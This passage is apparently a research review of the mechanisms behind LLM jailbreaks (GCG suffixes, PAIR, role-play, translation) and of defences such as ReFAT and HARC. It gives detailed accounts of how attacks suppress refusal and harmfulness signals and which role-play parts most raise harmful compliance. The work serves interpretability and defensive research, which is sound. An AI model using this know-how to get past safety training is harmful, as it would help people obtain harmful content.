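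Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5 it was 0.62. The pattern persisted when the researchers measured hijacking only on prompts that the model had refused, so it can't simply be a by-product of success. This answers much of the objection to the experiment on Qwen 1.8B. It also means that hijacking doesn't guarantee success, and a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

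A test of a possible defence gives further causal evidence. The researchers ranked the connections from the user's text to the template tokens by attention and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. They chose these connections without knowing which tokens belonged to a suffix.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | General knowledge score (MMLU) before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
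| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The starting rates are equal because the researchers built each test set to contain 60% successful prompts. Success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, less than the factor of up to ten they claim in the text. The small loss of general ability suggests the defence affects something fairly specific to the attack. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the defence and search for suffixes that avoid it.

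### Whether hijacking supports or replaces the direction account

The two accounts describe different stages of the same process. A suffix could draw attention away from the request, leaving the template tokens with less evidence of harm, so that activation along the refusal direction would stay weak. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* supports the first part of this sequence on several models, and presents its result as a more direct view of why activations move away from directions related to harm. Arditi and colleagues measured the later part on one model.

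If this is right, hijacking explains why a nonsense suffix lowers the signal along the refusal direction, which the direction account alone does not explain. Hijacking would replace that account only if suffixes stopped refusals without lowering the signal, and neither study found such a case.

However, nobody has tested the stages together in a single experiment. The dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes, whether or not that contribution is related to refusal. The researchers also replaced Y in the score with one fixed direction, computed by subtracting the average attention outputs for failed attacks from those for successful ones. The score was still linked to a suffix's success on other requests. A large part of the hijacking may therefore act along a few directions, but the researchers left to future work whether the refusal direction is one of them. They also did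 not study what the MLP components contribute.

A model may have more than one refusal direction that a suffix can suppress. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that both made agreement likely and suppressed one of their independent refusal directions. These suffixes greatly reduced that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Because the search rewarded this reduction, the result shows that a suffix can cause it, but not that ordinary GCG suffixes usually do. Still, a researcher who tracks only the original direction could miss part of an attack's effect.

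The attention explanation also depends on where the adversarial text is. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that when the optimised string comes before the request instead of after it, attention in most layers of a Llama model stays on the request even though the jailbreak succeeds. A string in that position can change how the model processes the request, so the jailbreak may work without drawing attention away from it. The paper suggests combining attention measurements with internal signals such as the refusal direction.

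Hijacking is harder still to apply to PAIR and TAP. Their prompts have no separate suffix, and the harmful request is part of the story or argument meant to make the model comply. If the model ignored the request, it would have nothing harmful to answer. The closest comparison in the hijacking study is with hand-written endings that demand agreement. These are also readable prose, and they dominated the template tokens far less than GCG suffixes did.

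## From late 2024: does the same direction account for PAIR and other attacks?

Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction under a single suffix, and never under a prompt written by another language model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested PAIR and three other attacks. They concluded that all four work by suppressing the refusal direction. If they are right, PAIR's cover stories and GCG's gibberish both weaken the same internal signal.

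### The shift that each attack causes

Yu and colleagues used three open models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Besides PAIR and GCG, they tried AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of human-written jailbreak templates. They applied each attack to 400 HarmBench requests and kept only the prompts that HarmBench's classifier classified as successful.

They computed the refusal direction at each layer as a difference of averages, much as Arditi and colleagues had. For each attack, they then calculated:

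shift = average activation with the attack − average activation for the same requests alone

If an attack suppresses the refusal direction, it should shift the model's average activation the opposite way. Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4), and the activations average (6, 7) on plain requests and (4, 3) on attacked ones. The shift is (−2, −4), and its cosine similarity with the reversed refusal direction, (−3, −4), is 0.98.

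All four attacks, including PAIR, produced shifts much closer to the reversed refusal direction than to a random one. This is a weak test, because two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of less than 0.02. A similarity of 0.5 would be far above chance, even though only a quarter of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction.

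PAIR also needs a stricter comparison than GCG, because it changes the length, tone and setting of the whole request. Some of the shift it causes may come from the style of the rewritten request, such as a story or a professional inquiry. Researchers could check this by having PAIR's attacker model rewrite harmless requests in the same style and measuring the resulting shift.

### Putting the direction back

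Yu and colleagues then left the successful jailbreaks in place and reset the activation along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests. If r̂ is the direction with length 1, x is the activation and m is the average projection for plain harmful requests, the new activation is:

x' = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂ + m r̂

If plain harmful requests have an average projection of 8 and a jailbreak lowers a request's projection to 3, the intervention raises it back to 8 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply, and Yu and colleagues describe the attacks as effectively disabled.

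Arditi and colleagues had not tried this with their suffix, so it was an important step from correlation towards causation. The size of the intervention was also reasonable, since it matched the level that harmful requests normally produce.

However, adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. The refusal signal is probably weak for any prompt the model is about to answer, and strengthening it may cause a refusal regardless of why it was weak. For example, a PAIR prompt might succeed by strengthening the model's tendency to follow instructions, and the refusal signal might fall only because the model is already about to answer. Restoring the signal could still stop the jailbreak, even though the weaker signal didn't cause it.

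The measured shift rules out one version of this objection, because it shows that the signal fell and that restoring it mostly replaced what was missing. Together, the two results suggest that these jailbreaks would usually have failed if the signal had stayed high. They don't show what caused the fall or whether it was enough to make the model comply.

### Controls for the restoration test

The most direct control would apply the same restoration to harmless requests rewritten in PAIR's style. If the model answered those but refused the jailbreaks, the restored signal would have to be acting together with something harmful that the model still detected. If it refused both, the restoration would have forced refusals whether or not the request was harmful. That result wouldn't disprove the direction account, because a true mediator of refusal might have the same effect, but it wouldn't distinguish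 that account from rival explanations either.

A second experiment would do the reverse. Researchers would take plain harmful requests, lower the refusal signal by exactly as much as PAIR does, and count how many the model answered. If the answer rate matched PAIR's success rate, the fall in the signal would be enough to explain the attack. If it was much lower, PAIR would have to have some other effect too.

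Yu and colleagues partly run the first control. They report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to open-ended questions. With the intervention, Llama-3 8B's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, and Gemma's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. A model that refused most ordinary questions would be very unlikely to score this well.

It is unclear which intervention these scores describe. According to the text, the researchers restored the direction to the harmful level, but the table's labels describe the opposite, lowering it to the harmless level. If the text is correct, restoration has little effect on ordinary questions, and the main objection is much weaker. That would be surprising, since Arditi and colleagues made models refuse ordinary requests by adding the direction. If the labels are correct, the scores don't measure the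 effect of restoration.

### Selecting successful prompts

Studying only successful jailbreaks can also make an attack appear to lower the refusal signal more than it does. Suppose plain harmful requests score 8 on the refusal direction, a model refuses anything above 6, and PAIR's rewrites are spread evenly from 4 to 12. The rewrites average 8, so PAIR doesn't change the signal on average. But only rewrites that score 6 or less succeed, and those average about 5, so a researcher who studies only the successes will find a drop of about 3.

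PAIR is especially prone to this problem because it tries many prompts for each request and stops at the first that works. In the example, the weak signal would still explain why the successful prompts worked, but role-play itself would not have weakened it. The failed prompts from the same searches would be a good comparison because they come from the same attacker and have much the same style.

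The choice of requests is another selection problem. Yu and colleagues later ran the attacks on 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judges. They also tested the requests without an attack, and with an attack that sets the model's activation along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests.

| Model | Plain requests | PAIR | Direction set to harmless level |
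|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.4% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 38.4% | 92.8% |

Gemma gave harmful replies to 28.7% of the plain requests. If PAIR also succeeded on all of those, about three-quarters of its successes on Gemma were on requests that needed no jailbreak. On Mistral, the share could be as high as 59%. Yu and colleagues chose prompts for the restoration test on which the attack had succeeded, but did not say that the model also had to refuse the plain request. Some of the jailbreaks they stopped may therefore have been for requests the model would have answered without an attack.

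The last column fits their explanation better. If PAIR works only by lowering the refusal signal, it should not succeed more often than an intervention that lowers the signal to the level for harmless requests. It doesn't on any of these models, whereas PAIR did succeed more often than removing the direction on two Llama-2 models with their default system prompt. On Llama-3 8B, though, the intervention succeeded on only about half the requests, so the direction may not control all of that model's refusals.

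### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues used their finding to design a defence called Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT). During training, they removed the refusal direction on about half of the harmful examples and taught the model to refuse anyway. Suppressing the direction should then be less effective as a jailbreak, because the model no longer depends on it to refuse.

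For comparison, they trained the same models on the same refusal examples without removing the direction. They also tried continuous adversarial training, which changes the numbers that represent the input to make a harmful reply as likely as possible. The table gives PAIR's success rates.

| Model | No extra training | Refusal examples only | Continuous adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
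| Llama-3 8B | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

ReFAT reduced PAIR's success rate by 50% to 70% compared with training on refusal examples alone. The training included no PAIR prompts, so this result is independent evidence that PAIR and removing the direction exploit a related weakness. It also avoids the main problem with the restoration test, because the researchers did not intervene on the direction while testing the trained models.

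On Llama-3 and Gemma, continuous adversarial training achieved most of the same improvement without targeting the refusal direction, which makes the improvement weaker evidence that the direction explains PAIR. After that training, PAIR's success rate on Gemma had fallen to 14.8%, but the model still gave harmful replies to 64.4% of requests when the researchers lowered the signal along the direction to its level for harmless requests. A model can become much more resistant to PAIR while still depending heavily on the direction to refuse. The training may have made the signal harder to suppress by changing the prompt's wording, or it may have blocked a way for PAIR to succeed without suppressing the signal.

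Some attacks also still worked against ReFAT. Yu and colleagues give examples of GCG suffixes that led the trained Llama model to answer in Italian or in slang. They suggest that the harmless instructions they used to compute the direction included too little language of this kind. This explanation resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed.

### Vectors from one attack that counter others

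Ball and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism without starting from the refusal direction. They computed a jailbreak vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between the activations for requests with and without the jailbreak, at the last token of the instruction. They then subtracted the vector for one type from the activations of successful jailbreaks of other types. If each type worked through its own mechanism, this should have had little effect.

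They tested 26 jailbreak types on seven open models and built vectors from the types that worked well enough on each model. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. A vector for translation into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, was less similar to the others, and a vector for happiness was less similar still.

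The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after the subtraction. For the third column, Ball and colleagues first removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along their harmfulness direction. The last column is a control that uses a random vector of the same length.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
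| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The vectors transferred well between jailbreak types. Vectors from readable jailbreaks stopped GCG suffixes, and on Qwen and both Vicuna models, the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak in the test. A random vector stopped far fewer and occasionally led to replies that no longer addressed the question.

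Based on the third column, much of the shared effect seems to come from the harmfulness direction, which may overlap with the refusal signal. But even without that component, the vectors worked better than random ones. On MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference, so most of the effect there must come from another shared component. The two newest Llama models have identical figures in this column, including the standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error.

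The objection to the restoration test applies here too. Jailbreak vectors tend to point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the model towards refusing. Subtraction may also have broader effects, because Qwen, where the jailbreaks failed most completely, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU. Ball and colleagues got better causal evidence when they added the vectors to plain harmful requests, which produced many more harmful replies than adding a random vector did. This shows that what the jailbreaks have in common can itself make a model comply.

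The 26 types do not include PAIR or TAP. Most are fixed templates and transformations from Wei and colleagues. The results show that very different jailbreaks can share a mechanism, but they suggest only by analogy that methods that use an attacker model share it too.

### PAIR with the refusal signal still active

In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied seven attacks on five open models. PAIR is the only one of the seven that uses an attacker model. The team's earlier preprint, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), classifies PAIR as a "multi-agent" attack because it relies on several language models working together. Neither *JailbreakScope* nor the study by Yu and colleagues includes TAP.

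He and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that push a model towards refusing or agreeing. For a head's output c, they calculated how much it favoured a typical refusal word over a typical word of agreement:

refusal score = (c's contribution to "Sorry") − (c's contribution to "Sure")

The exact words varied by model. In each model, the researchers identified one head that contributed most to refusal on harmful requests and another that contributed most to agreement on harmless ones, then measured both during each attack. In the table, 1 is the average on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

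| Model | Refusal head, harmless requests | Refusal head, PAIR | Agreement head, harmful requests | Agreement head, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.08 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.06 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.56 | 0.91 | −0.34 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.11 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

He and colleagues conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal signal, but for PAIR their figures clearly support this only on Vicuna 7B. On both Llama-2 models and on Vicuna 13B, the refusal head was about as active under PAIR as on a plain harmful request. On Llama-3 8B, which Yu and colleagues also tested, its activity moved only about a fifth of the way to its level for harmless requests. The agreement head changed much more, and on Llama-2 7B its activity rose almost to its level for harmless requests.

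Other attacks behaved differently from PAIR. With DeepInception, which nests a request inside several layers of fiction, the refusal head on Llama-2 7B fell to 0.10. PAIR's pattern looks more like the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, with a strong push towards agreement overcoming a refusal signal that remains active.

Probe results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, here to tell harmful requests from safe ones. On Llama-2 7B, the probes classified PAIR's prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the final ones, and DeepInception's as safe throughout. When the team converted the activations for an example PAIR prompt into likely next words, refusal words remained prominent from the middle layers to the last, and no words of agreement appeared.

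These findings may be compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. The refusal direction captures everything that consistently differs between harmful and harmless requests, which could include the model's preparation to agree. If it does, PAIR could lower the projection onto the refusal direction by strengthening the agreement signal, even if the refusal head stayed equally active. Neither team tested this, but a researcher could do so by measuring how much each head contributes to the fall in the projection.

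He and colleagues also measured only two heads, which is narrower than measuring the refusal direction. One head can keep producing a strong refusal signal while others weaken, and they didn't change either head's activity to see whether the replies changed. They also didn't say whether the averages in their table include failed prompts. PAIR succeeded on 30% to 52% of requests, depending on the model, so if the failures are included, they could account for much of the high refusal signal.

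Even so, He and colleagues report that some successful jailbreaks stay close to ordinary harmful requests in the model's activations. One possible explanation, from their analysis of whole replies, is that they count a reply as a success even if it begins with a refusal before providing the harmful content. In one such reply to an AutoDAN prompt, the refusal head was highly active during the opening words and much less active later. A measurement taken before the first word would show an intact refusal signal, although the attack eventually worked. If PAIR often succeeds this way, researchers will have to measure the refusal direction throughout the reply as well as in the prompt.

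### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks suppress one signal, a classifier trained to recognise successful jailbreaks of some types should also recognise those of other types. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,800 prompts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and adding the plain requests. They ran every prompt on five open models and used HarmBench's classifier to decide which ones succeeded.

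They then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The simplest probe was linear:

predicted probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the activation, and the probe learns the direction w and the number b from examples. Kirch and colleagues also trained two kinds of nonlinear probe, which can recognise patterns that don't lie along a single direction.

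When training and test prompts came from the same attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many of the probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, where all the probes did consistently better. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt and that no single direction accounts for them all.

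They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, both for making models comply with plain harmful requests and for making them refuse. At best, the changes meant to make models comply nearly doubled the success rate. This suggests that features related to jailbreak success are partly nonlinear, but it is weak evidence against the refusal direction. A linear probe finds the direction that best predicts success in its training examples, which may not be the one that controls refusal.

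### What the failed predictions can show

A probe can do well on familiar attacks without learning anything about how they work. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and another on 20 of 100. A probe that only identifies the attack can predict success for every prompt of the first kind and failure for every prompt of the second, and it will be right 80% of the time. This doesn't help it predict the results of a third attack. Kirch and colleagues' probes may have relied on such shortcuts, which would explain their poor predictions even if all the attacks shared a mechanism.

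The attacks also rarely succeeded on most of the models, so they provided few good examples. The median success rate was 4% on Gemma 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, 2% on Llama-3.2 3B and 10% on Qwen2.5 7B. Even the best attack on Llama-3.2 3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts. On Ministral 8B, where predictions carried over better, the median was 26% and the best attack worked more than 90% of the time. Kirch and colleagues note that this model had no explicit safety training, which might also make its failures more similar.

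The attack methods in the dataset are not adapted to each target model. PAIR and TAP keep revising a prompt until a particular model answers, so they select for whatever weakens that model's refusals. Their successful prompts might work more alike inside the model than fixed templates do, but these prompts might also exploit several weaknesses at once. We therefore can't confidently infer from the results of Kirch and colleagues whether PAIR and TAP prompts share a mechanism.

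Most importantly, different attacks could lower the same refusal signal while leaving different traces in the activations. A probe trained on cover stories might then fail to recognise suffixes. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features. A more direct test would measure how well the projection onto the refusal direction alone predicts jailbreak success across all 10,800 prompts.

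Still, if a large fall along one direction reliably distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones, a linear probe trained on nine attacks should have had a good chance of finding it. The poor results on four of the five models suggest that the difference is small or inconsistent. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, who compared successful jailbreaks with plain harmful requests. Failed jailbreaks may also lower the signal, and the size of the fall may be a poor predictor of which prompts will work.

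Ball and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A jailbreak that hides the request among poetry-writing tasks was one of those that lowered the harmfulness signal most, yet it succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play template lowered the signal less on Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 96% of requests.

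## 2025–2026: recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

A refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Yu and colleagues assumed that the two go together, so that suppressing the direction makes a request register as less harmful. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues showed that one can occur without the other. An attack might therefore work either by disguising the harm or by blocking the refusal of a request still recognised as harmful.

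### What each token position tracks

To separate recognition from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused. Many of the harmful requests came from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request. The harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

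They then checked whether each exception's activation x was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for accepted harmless ones:

score = cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, accepted harmless average)

Suppose a model answers a harmful request whose activation has a similarity of 0.7 with the first average and 0.5 with the second. The score is 0.2, so the request groups with the refused harmful ones even though the model answered it.

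At the last token of the user's text, the exceptions grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the last token of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model refused. This held on average for Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

The result at the last token of the input is not very surprising, since the model computes the first word of its reply from the activation there. The result at the end of the user's text is more informative, because it shows that the models detected harm in many requests they then answered.

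### A task that sets the two directions against each other

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's text, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction from activations at the end of the whole input, using refused and accepted requests. On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

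Both directions can cause refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the harm signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal alone is sometimes not enough.

To tell the directions apart, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. They added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

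| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | Tends to shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

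The evidence on the harmfulness direction is strong. Adding this direction to an ordinary request can make the model refuse, but here the model answered "Certainly". The direction therefore seems to change how the model assesses the request, not just its tendency to decline.

Most of the rows for the refusal direction are less decisive. Adding the direction favours words like "No" and subtracting it favours words like "Certainly", so the answer could stay the same even if the model's assessment of harm changed. The fourth row avoids this problem. If subtracting the direction had lowered the model's assessment of harm for a harmless request, the model would have kept answering "No". It tended to answer "Certainly" instead, which suggests that the direction acts mainly on the form of the reply.

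Training can separate the signals too. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading for those requests barely changed.

All three models are small. Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that the two signals can be separated. They don't claim to fully explain how models encode the signals, and they acknowledge that the two could be interleaved.

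### Jailbreaks that leave recognition intact

Zhao and colleagues next measured both signals under GCG suffixes, hand-built jailbreak templates and persuasive rewrites. Suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal so far that the request grouped with harmless ones.

They also turned the harmfulness measurement into a detector, which shows how often the model still recognised harm when each kind of jailbreak succeeded. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector classified as harmful.

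| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The suffix results agree with the 2023 finding that a suffix could stop refusals while harmful instructions remained easy to classify. For the other attacks, how well harm was hidden depended on the model as well as the method. Persuasion hid it best on the Llama models, and templates hid it best on Qwen2.

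Persuasion is the closest of the three to PAIR, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, detected at most 17.8% of the successful persuasion prompts on any model, so the target models often registered harm that it missed. Some rewrites may also have been milder than the original requests, which would make a low harmfulness reading partly correct.

When a request is translated, a model can also either miss the harm or recognise it and still not refuse. In *Minionese*, plain translation attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had an average success rate of about 8% in languages with the most training data and over 70% in those with much less. Classifiers trained on the model's activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests in most of these languages, although the model often failed to refuse. When the researchers wrote languages such as Korean in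 Latin letters, the harm signal seemed to collapse. But they measured the activations at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dominates, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

### PAIR measured along both directions

In July 2026, Chua, Wu and colleagues applied the two-signal approach to PAIR itself in *HARC*. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a training method they developed after measuring how jailbreaks affect the two signals. They computed both directions from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. They then measured successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

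| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Persona jailbreak | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

On these measurements, the persona jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal is still present. PAIR instead pushes the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless requests, while the refusal signal stays active.

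Chua and colleagues write in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. The PAIR result conflicts with this claim but fits the broader one in their abstract, that attacks suppress either direction.

The result also raises the question of why PAIR works, since the model should refuse if refusal depends on the refusal direction and PAIR leaves it active. Layer 27 may be too late to show the signal that controls the reply, as it falls outside the first 80% of layers, from which Arditi and colleagues chose their direction. Or a stronger push towards agreement may outweigh the refusal signal, as He and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2 suggested.

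The harmfulness result also needs cautious interpretation. PAIR's reading was negative at nearly every layer, most strongly in the first and last few. Chua and colleagues attribute this to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-minded questions. The strong effect in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing, suggests that some of it comes from surface wording. Chua and colleagues also took the reading only at the last token of the user's message, which may be some distance from the harmful part of a PAIR prompt. The harmless requests were ordinary ones, not rewrites in PAIR's style.

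The pattern is less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. At the layer Chua and colleagues show for that model in their main comparison, PAIR prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions. But in their analysis across layers, they report that PAIR made the harmfulness reading negative on both models.

### Reconciling this with the reversed refusal direction

Yu and colleagues had found that PAIR shifts activations against the refusal direction and that restoring the direction stops the attack. The two teams' results could both still be right, but the explanations for how are inferences, because neither team tested them.

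The two teams used different baselines for PAIR. Yu and colleagues measured the change from a plain harmful request, whereas Chua and colleagues describe a signal as active or suppressed relative to both harmful and harmless requests. If the refusal signal is 8 for plain harmful requests, 2 for harmless ones and 5 under PAIR, it has fallen by 3 but is still 3 above its harmless level.

Depth could also explain part of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and most different in layers 20 to 28. If PAIR weakens the harm signal in the middle layers, the signal along a refusal direction computed there would probably also fall. Because the two directions differ more in later layers, the refusal signal could be active at layer 27 even though it was weaker earlier.

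This explanation has gaps. The two directions come from different tokens, so a low harmfulness reading at one token doesn't imply a low refusal reading at the other. Qwen2.5 has no similar peak in the middle layers, so other models may not follow the same pattern. Yu and colleagues also used different models. A direct test would measure the same PAIR prompts along both directions at every layer, then restore each signal separately and count the refusals.

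### Harm recognised during the reply

Chua and colleagues also looked for harm recognition while the model was writing. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two more directions:

- harmfulness in the reply = average for harmful answers − average for harmless answers
- refusal in the reply = average for refusals − average for harmful answers

The models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so the researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction.

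On Llama-3.1-8B, replies to successful PAIR and persona prompts had strong readings on both new directions, while replies to the coding prompts had weaker ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, even if it did not recognise harm in the prompt, but that the signal arrives too late to change the reply.

This suggests that at least some PAIR rewrites disguise a harmful request instead of making it harmless, because replies to harmless requests should not produce a strong harmfulness reading.

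However, the researchers plotted each type of reply at the token where its signal peaked, which exaggerates how strong the signal is in general. The refusal reading is also hard to interpret. They built the refusal direction to separate refusals from harmful answers, so a successful jailbreak should have scored low on it.

The HARC training method tries to make both signals active whenever a prompt is harmful. If h is the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction and r is the similarity with the refusal direction, the penalty for a harmful prompt is:

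penalty = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

A prompt with h = −0.1 and r = 0.4 has a penalty of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so raising the harmfulness signal would reduce the penalty most. A similar penalty applies to the reply.

The table shows how harmful the replies to PAIR prompts were after different kinds of training. The scores are averages of a judge model's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In every row after the second, the training includes refusal examples and a constraint that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

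| Training | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Refusal examples only | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Refusal examples and constraint | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompt penalty added | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reply penalty added | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Both penalties added | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Compared with the third row, adding both penalties lowered the score by about two-thirds on Llama and 60% on Qwen. This supports the idea that the two signals matter for PAIR. But the prompt penalty raises both signals, so the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible for the drop.

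Refusal examples alone did slightly better on Llama, but the model then refused 24% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 3.5% after the full method. HARC therefore helps mostly by making the model more selective about what it refuses.

### Role-play taken apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied prompts that keep the harmful request word for word and surround it with role-play. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each request, with the same topic, form and requested output, and put both versions into the same role-play. This control, which the PAIR measurements lack, cancels much of the effect of style.

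Role-play reduced refusals on all four models tested, which came from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Refusal rates on plain harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and dataset. The average rates over four role-plays ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

To see what happened inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this for plain prompts, giving p, and again for role-play prompts, giving w, and calculated how much of the plain difference survived:

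share preserved = (w · p) / |p|²

If p is (3, 4) and w is (2, 3.5), the share is (6 + 14) / 25 = 0.8. If w is (1, 0), it is 3/25 = 0.12.

These examples are close to the measured values. On AdvBench requests where role-play ended the refusal, late layers in three models preserved 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests even though they no longer refused.

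When the model refused despite the role-play, it still preserved only 0.26 to 0.30 at those tokens. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the jailbreak fails, and the difference between success and failure is fairly small.

The comparison is imperfect because the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, except on Gemma, where neither had one. Gemma showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply, so the system message is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

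Chowdhury and colleagues also split each role-play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. Averaged across models and datasets, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4 points. The persona therefore mattered less than the scenario and closing instructions in these prompts, which is evidence against a purely persona-based explanation.

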